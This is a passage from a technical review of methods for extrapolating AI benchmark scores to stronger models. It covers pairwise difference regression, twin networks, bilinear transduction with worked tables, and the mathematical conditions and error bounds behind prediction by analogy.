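The improvement also depends on which inputs the tree uses. A tree can fit all nine ordered pairs perfectly by splitting on the compute of each member instead of on the difference in compute. It would put the target in the same group as the 10²⁵ model and predict 60% from every anchor. Both trees reproduce every measured gap, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. Tynes and colleagues give their forests both kinds of input, so a forest built their way could mix the two behaviours. Using only the difference would avoid this, but,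 as they point out, it assumes that the inputs two cases have in common do not affect the gap between them.

Tynes and colleagues compared ordinary and pairwise random forests on five chemical properties, using 50 to 200 training molecules. The ordinary forest's average error was 1.33 times the pairwise forest's on the task where pairing helped most, 1.03 times on the two where it helped least, and 1.09 times over all tasks. They chose the test molecules at random from the same collections as the training molecules, so this is a modest gain inside the measured range.

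The twin network of Wetzel and colleagues has two hidden layers and is trained on every pair in both orders. It had a lower error than a similar ordinary network on nine of ten randomly split data sets, which included house prices, concrete strength and simulated circuits. The error fell from 3.09 to 2.55 for house prices and from 0.98 to 0.52 for the energy efficiency of buildings. Training took 15 to 40 times as long, which matters little for a data set of a few hundred AI models.

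Wetzel (2023), in *How to get the most out of Twinned Regression Methods*, looked for the source of these gains using random splits of nine data sets. Averaging over all anchors reduced the error by 5% to 50% compared with using one. Using only the nearest anchor usually did worse than using all of them, but seven data sets had a best number of nearest anchors, typically between 16 and 64. In a forecast for a stronger model, the nearest anchors are the strongest measured models, and a new benchmark may have results for fewer than 16 models.

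On most of the data sets, about 8 to 16 pairs per training case were enough to match the accuracy of using all pairs. On the other two, wine quality and the build-up of chemicals in living things, more pairs made the predictions worse. Wetzel suggests checking for this and dropping the method if it happens. He thinks twin networks work best when the target varies smoothly and the inputs almost completely determine it. Scores pooled across developers scatter widely at any level of compute, so a forecaster should check whether adding pairs makes predictions worse before using a twin network on them.

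### Disagreement among anchors

Each anchor gives its own prediction, so the forecaster can also use the spread of these predictions to judge how reliable their average is. In the experiments of Tynes and colleagues, the rank correlation between this spread and the actual error ranged from 0.2 to about 0.65 across tasks. On two of the five tasks, discarding the half of the test molecules with the largest spread cut the average error by more than half.

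For a straight line, the spread is the same for every target, so it contains no information about the target. Tynes and colleagues prove that this holds for any separable predictor. In the running example, the predictions from the three anchors differ by 0.02 on the logit scale for both the 10²⁶ model and the 10²⁸ model, although the second prediction is much further beyond the data. On raw scores, the three anchors give identical predictions, even when the predicted score is an impossible 105%.

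The range of predictions from the tree's anchors widens at first, from 60–75% for the 10²⁶ model to 60–90% for the 10²⁷ model. It stays at 60–90% for the 10²⁸ model because every gap has reached its maximum.

Another check uses the fact that real gaps add up. If F(a,b) is the predicted gap between models a and b, then for any three models

F(a,b) + F(b,c) + F(c,a) = 0

should hold. The tree fails this test. It predicts 15 points between the 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ models and 30 between the 10²⁵ and 10²³ models, which together make 45, but it predicts only 30 between the 10²⁶ and 10²³ models directly. At least one of the three predictions must be wrong, although the check cannot identify which.

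The predictions from different anchors can agree and still be wrong, because they all use the same fitted function and the same target inputs. If the function is wrong about the target, all the predictions can shift together. Wetzel and colleagues showed this by training a network on a simple curve with one interval hidden. Inside that interval, the network's error was consistently larger than the spread among its anchors' predictions. They recommend treating a larger spread than on ordinary test cases as a warning that the error is probably larger too, but the spread does not show how large the error is.

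### Noise and shared models

The gap between two models' scores contains the noise of both scores. On a 100-question test, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap has an error of about 7 points, almost half of the 15-point gap between neighbouring models in the running example. The error is smaller if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sampling errors, the gap's error is about 5 points.

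Pairing also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, but the 99 differences between one model and each of the others are enough to calculate the rest. *Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2024) points out that pairs sharing a case are not independent, even if the original cases were. Software that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the certainty of its estimates. For a straight line fitted to n models with independent errors, the reported standard error of the slope is too small by a factor of about √(n/2), which is about 7 for a hundred models.

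The overlap can also spoil a backtest. If the tester hides pairs at random, the training data may include the gaps between models A and B and between B and C, which add up to the hidden gap between A and C. The tester has to hide whole models by removing every pair that contains one of them.

Leaving out some pairs saves computing time, but leaving out the wrong ones makes the estimated slope less precise. *Efficient Pairwise Difference Learning* (Georges, Belaid and Rodrigues, 2026) found, in classification tests on nearly 200 data sets, that keeping only one order of each pair cut computing time by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. Little information is lost because the reversed pair contains the same two cases. Keeping only neighbouring pairs loses more. With ten models at equal steps of compute, the average gap between neighbours depends only on the weakest and strongest models,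 because the other eight scores cancel. If the scores have independent errors of equal size, the slope's standard error is then about 1.4 times as large as with all the pairs.

### Tests outside the measured range

The results above for forests and twin networks come from random splits, so they provide little evidence of how the methods perform on stronger targets. Wetzel and colleagues also ran a test closer to a capability split, using four data sets, none of which concerned AI models. They withheld the quarter of the cases whose target values lay beyond a threshold, trained on half of the data, and used part of the rest as an in-range test. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the twin network and for an ordinary network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

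| Data | Dropout network, in range | Dropout network, out of range | Twin network, in range | Twin network, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 4.43 | 11.54 | 4.47 | 11.73 |
| Concrete strength | 6.64 | 10.20 | 4.41 | 5.00 |
| Energy efficiency | 3.74 | 3.69 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Random polynomial | 0.075 | 0.520 | 0.022 | 0.207 |

Outside the range, the twin network had a lower error than the ordinary network with dropout on three of the four data sets. But its error still rose on all four, by 13% for concrete strength and to more than nine times the in-range figure for the polynomial. The comparison also favors the twin network, because dropout had made the ordinary network worse on the same three data sets in the earlier random splits. An ordinary network without dropout might have narrowed the gap, but the out-of-range test did not include one.

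Wang and King provide much broader evidence on a different task. They compared pairwise and standard regression on thousands of data sets about drugs, gene expression and materials. They measured how well each method identified cases with values above everything in the training data, and cases in the top 10% of the whole data set. The pairwise version did far better. For AI models, the equivalent would be predicting which new models will beat the current record, which is useful when choosing models to test. A method can do this well and still predict the scores themselves with large errors.

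The closest of these experiments to predicting a test-taker's score is in *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026). Rashidi, Bain and colleagues trained a network on pairs of brain scans from 108 people to predict which person in each pair had done better on a test of spatial ability. They then estimated each person's score by finding the scores at which the network's predictions were most uncertain. On a mental-rotation test, the average error for held-out people was 0.65 standardised units, compared with 0.92 for a similar network that predicted scores directly. However, the people used for comparison at prediction time included the held-out group, with their true scores. A forecaster would not have the true score of an unmeasured model.

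## Prediction by analogy: bilinear transduction

In a regression on score gaps, different functions of the two models' inputs can fit the measured gaps equally well but give different predictions for a stronger model. Bilinear transduction restricts the choice by treating the prediction as an analogy, in which the target model relates to its anchor as one measured model relates to another. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) introduced the method and tested it on simple curves, simulated robots and the gripping of objects.

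*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) illustrates the idea with a cannon. Someone has recorded test shots at launch speeds from 30 to 60 and needs to predict the path of a shot at 65. An ordinary neural network's predictions level off at the edge of the recorded speeds, so its predicted shot falls short. Prediction by analogy starts from the recorded shot at 60 and applies the change observed between slower shots whose speeds also differed by 5.

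### The algorithm

Let x be a case's inputs and y the value to predict. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Rewrite each x as x′ + Δ, where x′ is the input of another measured case, the anchor, and Δ is the input difference.
2. Set up two neural networks. One, f, turns Δ into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The other, g, turns x′ into a vector of the same length.
3. Predict y as the inner product ⟨f(Δ), g(x′)⟩. This means multiplying the first number in one vector by the first in the other, the second by the second, and so on, then adding up the products.
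4. Train both networks on all pairs of different measured cases, so that ⟨f(xᵢ − xⱼ), g(xⱼ)⟩ comes as close as possible to yᵢ.
5. For a target, list the measured cases whose difference from it is within a distance ρ of some difference between two measured cases. Pick one of them at random as the anchor and calculate the inner product.

"Bilinear" means that the prediction is linear in each vector when the other is fixed, though the networks that produce the vectors can be highly nonlinear. "Transduction" means predicting a particular case by comparing it with measured cases.

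Bilinear transduction predicts the target's score directly, whereas the difference-based regression of the previous section predicts the gap between the target's score and the anchor's. The networks in bilinear transduction receive the anchor's inputs but not its score. If a good training recipe made the anchor score higher than its inputs would suggest, difference-based regression carries that advantage over to the target. Bilinear transduction does so only if the inputs contain some information about the recipe.

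In the running example, the three measured models used 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The target at 10²⁶ is one tenfold step above the strongest model and two above the middle one. Some measured models are also one or two steps apart, so either the strongest or the middle model can be the anchor. The weakest model cannot, because it is three steps below the target and no two measured models are that far apart. The target at 10²⁸ has no anchor, because it is at least three steps above every measured model.

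### Filling the missing corner

The target's input never appears in the data, but it combines an anchor and a difference that each appear there. This is easiest to see in a table with a row for each anchor and a column for each difference.

| Anchor | One tenfold step up | Two tenfold steps up |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 45% (the 10²⁴ model) | 60% (the 10²⁵ model) |
| 10²⁴ | 60% (the 10²⁵ model) | ? (the 10²⁶ target) |

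The inner product limits how the rows can differ. If each vector contains only one number, every row must be a multiple of every other row. The second row is 60/45 times the first, so the missing score is 60 × 60/45 = 80%. For larger tables, Netanyahu and colleagues divide the entries into four blocks and use the formula

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂

where M₂₂ is the missing corner, the other three blocks are known, and M₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M₁₁, the matrix equivalent of dividing by it. The formula is exact if the vectors are no longer than the known blocks can determine. Netanyahu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for trained networks, under conditions that the next section examines.

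One number per vector is too few for the running example, because each step would then multiply the score by the same factor, whereas the first step multiplies it by 1.5 and the second by 1.33. A straight line needs two numbers per vector. If Δ is measured in tenfold steps, f(Δ) can be (1, 15Δ) and g(x′) can be (the line's value at x′, 1). Their inner product is the line's value at the anchor x′ plus 15 points per step.

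Filling in a table with two-number vectors takes more data, so suppose a fourth model, trained with 10²² operations, scores 15%. The table now also has a column for a difference of zero, where each model is its own anchor.

| Anchor | No step | One step up | Two steps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 10²³ | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 10²⁴ | 45% | 60% | ? |

In the first two columns, the third row equals twice the second row, minus the first row. Applying this rule to the missing entry gives 2 × 60 − 45 = 75%, which is the straight-line forecast.

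This calculation is very sensitive to noise. Suppose the weakest model had scored 19% instead of 15%, a change of about one standard error on a 100-question benchmark. To match the known entries, the third row must now be 4.67 times the second minus 5 times the first. These weights are large because the first two rows are now nearly proportional in their known columns. The missing score becomes 55%, so the forecast for a stronger model is below the 60% that a weaker one has already reached. A trained network may be less sensitive, because it fits all the pairs together instead of solving for one row exactly.

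### Curves that repeat and curves that don't

Netanyahu and colleagues first tested the method on curves with a single input. In most tests, they trained it on inputs from 20 to 40 and tested it on inputs from 10 to 20 and 40 to 50. Ordinary networks fitted the training range well but failed outside it. Bilinear transduction was accurate on a sawtooth and a curve that mixed two repeating patterns. It also succeeded on a pattern whose repeats grew taller each time, where a network designed for shifted patterns failed.

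It did much worse on a polynomial of degree 8, trained on inputs from −1 to 1 and tested out to ±1.6. Netanyahu and colleagues explain the contrast by the symmetries of repeating curves, which give the table of anchors and differences a simple structure. But suitable vectors also exist for the polynomial. Expanding (x′ + Δ)⁸ gives nine terms, each a power of Δ multiplied by a power of x′, so vectors of nine numbers can represent any polynomial of that degree exactly. The networks probably have difficulty finding these vectors because many others fit almost as well over the narrow range of training inputs.

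The method's success on repeating curves is weak evidence that it can extrapolate benchmark scores, which rise with compute and do not repeat. It can represent a straight line on the logit scale with only two numbers per vector, but a forecaster who expects a straight line can fit one directly.

### Gripping objects outside the training range

A more demanding experiment used scans of a bottle, a mug and a teapot, each scan reduced to 12 numbers, to predict the point where a robot should grip the object. In the test scans, the objects were larger, farther away and turned to angles that did not occur in the 1,000 training scans. The table gives average errors, first with separate training for each object and then with training on all three together.

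| Method | Mug | Bottle | Teapot | Mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.068 | 0.026 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Ordinary network | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Anchor and difference, no inner product | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.112 |
| Bilinear transduction | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

The third method used the same anchor and difference as bilinear transduction but processed them together in a single ordinary network. On the mixed objects, it was barely better than the network without an anchor. Rewriting the input as an anchor and a difference therefore helps little by itself, and most of the improvement comes from the inner product.

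The error of 0.018 also depended on extra information, the object labels that Netanyahu and colleagues used during training to pair mugs only with mugs and teapots only with teapots. In a separate comparison with a fixed network size, bilinear transduction had an error of 0.027 with these labels and 0.068 without them, while an ordinary network of that size had an error of 0.124.

The pairs can also be chosen without labelling every object. In a variant called weighted transduction, another network learns how much weight to give each pair. Netanyahu and colleagues trained this network on 300 suitable pairs and 300 unsuitable ones, and the error fell to 0.024.

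The linear formula did much better against bilinear transduction when only one thing changed at a time. Netanyahu and colleagues ran six tests in which they only rotated or only enlarged an object, and the linear formula was at least as accurate as bilinear transduction in five of them. It also matched bilinear transduction when a simulated robot arm reached towards targets in a new direction, where both methods had an error of 0.007. When the arm pushed an object to such targets, the error was 0.02 for bilinear transduction and 0.258 for the linear formula. Predicting scores from compute alone is closer to the easy cases, where the linear formula was enough.

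### Choosing the anchor

The difference between the anchor and the target should resemble a difference already seen, so the anchor is not necessarily the measured model most like the target. In an invented example, the two inputs are the base-10 logarithm of training compute and the release date in years after the start of 2023. The measured models are P at (24, 0), Q at (25, 1) and R at (25.5, 1.2), and the target is at (26, 2).

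| Possible anchor | Target minus anchor | Closest difference between measured models | Distance between the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2) | R − P = (1.5, 1.2) | 0.94 |
| Q | (1, 1) | Q − P = (1, 1) | 0 |
| R | (0.5, 0.8) | Q − P = (1, 1) | 0.54 |

Q is a better anchor than R because the target differs from Q exactly as Q differs from P, even though R has the most compute and is closest to the target. When no match is exact, the choice of anchor depends on the units used for compute and date. Here, a tenfold increase in compute counts as much as a year. If dates were measured in months, they would dominate the distances.

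A poor anchor can make the prediction much less accurate. Ousherovitch and Wang extend the method from single inputs to whole tasks, such as predicting an unfamiliar curve from a familiar one and the change between them. In a test on polynomials of degree 9, their error was 0.73 with the best-ranked anchor, 0.80 with the third-ranked one and 4.67 with a random one. They caution that the method works only when the tasks are related in a way the training examples already show.

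Later work in robotics replaces fixed rules for choosing the anchor with learned ones. Song, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Compositional Conservatism*, apply the method to learning from recorded behaviour, where comparing every new situation with all the recorded ones would take too much computation. They train a separate component to move from an unfamiliar situation to a familiar one in a few simulated steps, and the situation it reaches becomes the anchor. This generally improved the four existing algorithms they tried and worked better than choosing anchors by a fixed rule.

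Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bilinear Flow Policy* that the original method ensures that the difference is familiar but largely assumes that the table has a simple structure. Their system first collects anchors from a similar stage of the robot's task, then ranks them with a network trained to recognise which anchors lead to accurate predictions on held-out examples. In five simulated tasks with goals outside the training range, the robot succeeded 79% of the time, 2.63 times the rate of a comparable system without anchors and 1.36 times that of the best competing method designed for extrapolation.

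Jung and colleagues also propose two checks to make before using the system. The first is the error on held-out cases inside the range, which helps to choose between trained networks. The second is how familiar the difference between target and anchor is, which helps to identify the targets that the chosen network can handle. This second check needs only inputs, so a forecaster could make it for an AI model that does not exist yet.

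### Materials and molecules above the training range

In most of these experiments, the inputs were outside the training range. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on outputs higher than any in the training data, which is closer to predicting a record benchmark score. They used 12 properties of solid materials, with 312 to 14,123 samples each, and four properties of molecules, with 643 to 4,200 each. As in a capability split of AI models, they withheld the 5% of samples with the highest values for each property, set aside a random 5% of the rest as an in-range test, and trained on the remainder.

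They changed the algorithm in two ways. They trained only on pairs in which the anchor had the lower value, so the networks always learned to predict upwards. They also chose, from the suitable anchors, the one whose difference from the target best matched a difference in the training data, instead of picking one at random.

One of the paper's examples is B₄ReU, a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium. To predict how strongly it resists compression, the method chose BiHoPd as the anchor, because B₄ReU differs from BiHoPd much as B₄ReTh differs from BiDyPd, and B₄ReTh and BiDyPd were both in the training data. The two differences are similar because BiDyPd is BiHoPd with dysprosium in place of holmium, its neighbour in the periodic table, and B₄ReTh is B₄ReU with thorium in place of uranium, which is nearly a neighbour. As in the invented case above, the anchor does not have to resemble the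 target closely.

For solids, Segal and colleagues compared the method with ridge regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, and with two specialised systems, MODNet and CrabNet. For molecules, they compared it with a random forest, an ordinary neural network and a specialised network called Chemprop. The table gives average errors and true positive rates for six of the 16 properties. The true positive rate is the share of withheld samples that a method correctly predicts to be above the training range. The best other method may differ between columns.

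| Property | Error, best other method | Error, bilinear | In-range error, bilinear | True positive rate, best other method | True positive rate, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression (AFLOW data) | 59.3 | 47.4 | 13.1 | 20% | 34% |
| Resistance to compression (Materials Project data) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 19.4 | 31% | 50% |
| Band gap, an electronic property (AFLOW data) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.61 | 3% | 13% |
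| Strength of steel | 731 | 591 | 156 | 0% | 0% |
| Solubility of molecules in water | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 36% | 27% |
| Energy of dissolving in water (FreeSolv data) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 6% | 78% |

Segal and colleagues report that bilinear transduction improved the true positive rate threefold for solids and 2.5-fold for molecules. Averaged over the 12 properties of solids, the rate was 18% for bilinear transduction and 6% for CrabNet, the best of the other methods, so bilinear transduction still missed about four fifths of the record materials. Averaged over the four properties of molecules, the rate was 28% for bilinear transduction and 11% for Chemprop, but the whole gain came from FreeSolv. On the other three properties, Chemprop averaged 13% and bilinear transduction 11%.

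The improvement in average error was smaller. Bilinear transduction had the lowest error on 10 of the 12 properties of solids and on all four properties of molecules. For solids, its error was at most 24% below that of the best other method, and on several properties the difference was within the margin of error. Its error was usually much larger outside the range than inside it. Inside the range, CrabNet was more accurate on all 12 properties of solids, so a forecaster would have no reason to use bilinear transduction for models similar to those already measured.

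For the six AFLOW properties, Segal and colleagues reported bilinear transduction's best results from a search over 24 network settings, chosen by error on the withheld samples. They say the settings made little difference, but a forecaster cannot choose settings using scores that do not exist yet. They also note that the original guarantees may not fully apply, because they concern unfamiliar inputs rather than unusually high values.

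The steel data are the smallest set, with 312 samples, so they are the closest in size to a typical collection of AI models. Bilinear transduction did not place any of the record steels above the training range. It still ranked steels well, scoring 0.67 in a separate test of what share of a method's top picks were among the best materials, where the other methods scored zero. A similar result for AI models would help someone decide which new models to test first, but the predicted scores would be too low.

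Methods that don't use analogies can also predict beyond the highest measured value. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) used networks already trained on a large collection of other materials to describe each new material in numbers, then fitted a simple regression to those numbers. For materials whose energies were outside the training range, the error was 0.205, compared with 0.378 for a network trained directly on the task. They did not test bilinear transduction. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to fit a simple curve to a capability score inferred from many other benchmarks, as Ruan and colleagues did.

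### Setting it up for AI models

A short search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no application of bilinear transduction to AI benchmark scores, though a more thorough search might find one. The closest learned predictor of benchmark scores is Hu and colleagues' network, which extends a model's own accuracy curve over time without using analogies between models. A forecaster could set up bilinear transduction as follows.

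1. **Inputs.** For an untrained model, use the logarithms of planned compute, parameters and training text, together with the expected release date. With logarithms, equal differences mean equal ratios, so a tenfold increase counts the same at every scale. If the model already exists, its results on other benchmarks can be added. Each input needs rescaling so that none dominates the distances.
2. **Scores.** Convert scores to the logit scale.
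3. **Pairs.** Train on pairs from the same model family in which the anchor has the lower score. Family labels then do the job that object labels did in the gripping experiment.
4. **Vectors.** Start with one or two numbers per vector and use more only if a backtest on stronger models supports it.
5. **Anchor.** Choose the measured model whose difference from the target best matches a difference within a family, and make no prediction if the best match is poor.

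The choice of score conversion matters more here than in ordinary prediction. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, considers both the logit scale and replacing each score with its rank among the measured models. Ranks work for filling gaps inside the range, but they cannot show how far a new record exceeds the old one.

Bilinear transduction may improve on a single straight line because it lets the effect of extra compute depend on the anchor. With f(Δ) = (1, Δ) and g(x′) = (level, slope), the prediction is the anchor's level plus the anchor's slope times Δ. This formula can represent the difference in slope that Ruan and colleagues found between Llama 2 and OPT models. To predict the slope for a new family, however, the inputs must include something that explains why slopes differ, such as the quality of the training text, and developers often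 don't publish that information.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark results have a simple structure. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* arranged scores in a table of models and benchmarks, and predicted hidden scores best when it represented each model and each benchmark by a vector of two numbers. A strong new model with no result on a hard benchmark leaves a gap in that table much like the missing corner above. But the table for bilinear transduction has anchors and differences as its rows and columns, so the finding does not show that two numbers would be enough there.

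The small number of models is a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI notes that forecasters typically have only tens of data points per task, which is why its early backtest used simple formulas with few adjustable parameters. Even the smallest networks that Netanyahu and colleagues tried would have thousands of parameters. As with difference-based regression, forming more pairs of models adds no new scores.

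Longer vectors make the shortage of measured models worse. In the exact calculation used for the tables above, with models at equal steps of compute, vectors of one number need at least two measured models, and vectors of two numbers need four. Vectors of 32 numbers, the length Netanyahu and colleagues used for gripping, would need 64. Trained networks tend to fit smooth curves and might need fewer, but nobody has shown this for benchmark scores.

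Larger collections exist. Zhang and colleagues had results for more than 7,000 models when they estimated capability boundaries. But many of those are post-trained versions of the same base model, so they have the same training compute. Pairing two versions of the same base model gives a compute difference of zero, even if their scores are far apart, so the collection contains far fewer useful compute differences than one would expect from its size.

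## When equal input differences give equal score differences

Regression on score gaps and bilinear transduction both apply a pattern found in pairs of weaker models to a stronger model, which works only if inputs and scores are related in a suitable way. The strictest requirement is that the score gap between two models depends only on the gap between their inputs. For example, if increasing compute tenfold from 10²³ operations adds 15 points, increasing it tenfold from 10²⁵ must also add 15 points.

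### Why the strict condition forces a straight line

Let x be a model's compute, counted in tenfold steps above 10²³ operations, and let h(x) be its score. The strict condition is that, for every x and every Δ,

h(x + Δ) − h(x) = k(Δ)

where k is some function of the difference alone. If h is continuous, it must be a straight line. The proof has three steps:

1. Setting x = 0 gives k(Δ) = h(Δ) − h(0). With a(x) as shorthand for h(x) − h(0), the condition becomes a(x + Δ) = a(x) + a(Δ), which mathematicians call Cauchy's functional equation.
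2. Adding n equal steps gives a(nx) = n·a(x), and dividing one step into m equal parts gives a(1/m) = a(1)/m. So a(x) = a(1)·x whenever x is a fraction.
3. Every other number has fractions as close to it as one likes, so by continuity a(x) = a(1)·x everywhere. Therefore h(x) = h(0) + a(1)·x.

We can replace the continuity assumption with the assumption that scores never fall as compute rises. With several inputs, the same argument shows that each input has its own slope.

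A sloping line eventually leaves the range from 0% to 100%, so no benchmark score that changes with compute can meet the strict condition at every level of compute. A score can meet it over a limited range, as in the running example of three models, where each score differs from the next by exactly 15 points.

The condition can also hold on another scale. Suppose the gaps are equal after the forecaster converts each score s to G(s), where G is continuous and always increasing. The proof then shows that G(h(x)) must be a straight line, so choosing a scale and assuming equal gaps on it determines the shape of the score curve. Equal gaps in the logarithm of the score mean that the score grows exponentially, and equal gaps on the logit scale mean that it follows an S-curve.

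### Functions that preserve analogies

Cunha, Lepage and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Analogical Inference from Boolean to Continuous Domains*, work out which curves follow from a whole family of scales. They call four positive numbers a, b, c and d an analogy in power p if

aᵖ + dᵖ = bᵖ + cᵖ

With p = 1, this is the ordinary case, in which d exceeds c by as much as b exceeds a. As p approaches 0, equal differences turn into equal ratios. A function preserves analogies if it turns every analogy among inputs, in given powers, into an analogy among outputs in a given power q. Cunha and colleagues prove that a continuous function does this only if it has the form

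f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (a₁x₁^p₁ + … + aₙxₙ^pₙ + b)^(1/q)

where none of the coefficients is negative. Their proof converts all the powers to 1 and then uses Cauchy's equation, so these functions are again straight lines on rescaled inputs and outputs. The powers in the theorem are positive. Unless such a function is constant, it grows without limit, so it cannot describe a score with a ceiling.

Choosing the power to suit the data is risky, because a perfect fit to four models is no evidence that the power is right. Cunha and colleagues note that any four increasing positive numbers form an analogy in exactly one power. Suppose four models at equal steps of compute score 15%, 30%, 50% and 60%. These scores form an exact analogy in a power of about 1.45, though not an ordinary analogy.

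The paper also bounds the error for functions that approximately preserve analogies. In the ordinary case, the prediction for the fourth output is f(b) + f(c) − f(a). If f is always within δ of a function that preserves analogies, this prediction is wrong by at most 4δ, one δ for each of the three known values and one for the target. For example, if a relation stays within 2 points of a straight line, the error is at most 8 points. But the bound requires f to stay within δ at the target too, which a forecaster cannot check. In the running example, the S-curve with a 100% ceiling is within half a point of the plain line at all three measured models, but 14 points below it at 10²⁸ operations.

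Cunha and colleagues ran no forecasting experiments, but they found a counterexample to an earlier bound for yes-or-no outcomes. In their example, the outcome is "yes" only when all four yes-or-no inputs are "yes", so it differs from a constant "no" in one of the 16 possible cases. The earlier bound implied that at most 25% of possible training sets would lead to any wrong prediction, but the actual share is at least 42%. If the training set lacks the one exceptional case, every prediction by analogy for that case is "no". A benchmark that requires four skills at once could mislead a forecaster in the same way if no measured model has all four.

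### The weaker condition

Bilinear transduction does not require equal gaps. It requires only that vectors f(Δ) and g(x′) exist for which

h(x′ + Δ) = ⟨f(Δ), g(x′)⟩ = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + fₙ(Δ)gₙ(x′)

The number of product terms, n, is the length of the vectors. Mathematicians call an equation of this form a Levi-Civita equation. Gselmann, Małolepszy and Matkowski (2026) explain in *Perturbations of Cauchy differences* that all its solutions are exponential polynomials of degree at most n. An exponential polynomial is a sum of terms, each a polynomial multiplied by an exponential. *Characterization of field homomorphisms through Pexiderized functional equations* (2018) gives the underlying theorem for continuous functions, the case that matters for score curves. The exponents can be complex numbers, so sine waves are also exponential polynomials.

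| Relation | How h(x′ + Δ) splits | Product terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, ce^(kx) | ce^(kx′) · e^(kΔ) | 1 |
| Straight line, a + wx | h(x′) · 1 + 1 · wΔ | 2 |
| Exponential approach to a ceiling, c − ae^(−kx) | c · 1 − ae^(−kx′) · e^(−kΔ) | 2 |
| Sine wave, sin x | sin x′ · cos Δ + cos x′ · sin Δ | 2 |
| Quadratic, a + bx + cx² | h(x′) · 1 + (b + 2cx′) · Δ + 1 · cΔ² | 3 |
| S-curve on raw scores | no finite sum | infinitely many |
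| S-curve on the logit scale, floor and ceiling known | same as the straight line | 2 |

The Chinchilla formula for loss also qualifies. If the inputs are ln N and ln D, it is a constant plus two exponentials, so it needs three terms. Because its form is already known, a forecaster can fit its five numbers directly, without networks that learn the vectors.

On raw scores, the S-curve is not an exponential polynomial. Below its midpoint, σ(z) equals e^z − e^(2z) + e^(3z) − …, and because these exponentials all grow at different rates, no finite number of terms can replace the sum. If the forecaster knows the floor and ceiling, then

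ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score)) = a + bx

which is a straight line. With the wrong ceiling, the converted curve is no longer straight and again needs infinitely many terms.

A noise-free calculation shows how much this matters. On the logit line fitted to the running example, models with 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations would score 18.7%, 30.1%, 44.7% and 60.2%. Suppose a forecaster puts these raw scores into the previous section's table of anchors and differences and fills the missing corner with two-number vectors. To extrapolate further, the forecaster treats each prediction as a measured score and applies the rule again.

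| Compute | S-curve | Two terms on raw scores | Two terms on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| 10²⁷ | 84% | 64% | 84% |
| 10²⁸ | 91% | 15% | 91% |

The two-term formula that matches the four raw scores exactly is a growing wave, and it starts to fall soon after the last measured model. Its error at 10²⁶ is only 3 points, so a test one step beyond the data would have given little warning of this fall.

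Longer vectors can come closer to the S-curve. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023), Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, who also worked on bilinear transduction, allow infinitely many terms if the later ones matter less and less. In one version, the strength of the i-th term must shrink at least as fast as 1/i^(1+γ), for some γ above zero. They prove that a two-stage training procedure then brings the error in the missing corner down to zero as the data grow. Their guarantee for ordinary one-stage training requires γ above 3 and well-behaved vectors. However, a result about growing data is of limited use to someone with a dozen models.

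### The guarantee and its assumptions

Netanyahu and colleagues prove a limit on bilinear transduction's error outside the training range. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. Coverage. One can divide the anchors into two groups and the differences into two groups, which splits the table into four blocks. The training data must cover three of the blocks, and only the fourth may be missing. A number κ, which is at least 1, measures how thinly the data cover the combinations that the prediction needs.
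2. Low rank. Vectors of a fixed length p exist that give the true score for every target from every permitted anchor. No true score is larger than M.
3. Non-degenerate factors. In the top-left block, where both the anchors and the differences are familiar, the true vectors must vary in all p directions. A number σ measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least.

If all three hold, then

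R_test ≤ κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) · R_train

where R_test is the mean squared error on the targets and R_train is the mean squared error inside the training range. (In the appendix's proof, σ² is the product of the smallest variation among f's vectors and the smallest variation among g's.) The bound also requires R_train to be no more than σ²/(4κ), but above that level it would be too loose to be useful anyway.

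R_train is the average error over everything that could occur inside the training range, not only over the models used for fitting. A large network can match the scores of a few dozen models perfectly and still have a high R_train.

The third assumption rules out known blocks that don't constrain the missing corner. Suppose every weak model scores 0% on a new benchmark, so the three known blocks contain only zeros. One-number vectors can then produce any value in the missing corner. Simchowitz and colleagues state the general rule that the top-left block must have the same rank as the whole table, because otherwise several completions are possible.

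Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be very loose. For a table, Netanyahu and colleagues show that the error in the missing corner is at most 8εM²/σ². Here ε is the largest error in any known block, M is the size of the largest known block, and σ is the smallest singular value of the top-left block. If the rows of that block are proportional, σ is zero. The size of a block, or of its error, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

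The previous section filled in a table for four models that score 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. Its top-left block has rows (15, 30) and (30, 45), so σ is 3.54, and M is 75. If the known blocks contain an error of 1 point, we can therefore guarantee only that the forecast of the missing score is off by less than about 3,600 points. In practice the calculation is much less sensitive. For example, raising the weakest model's score by 1 point lowers the forecast from 75% to 73.75%.

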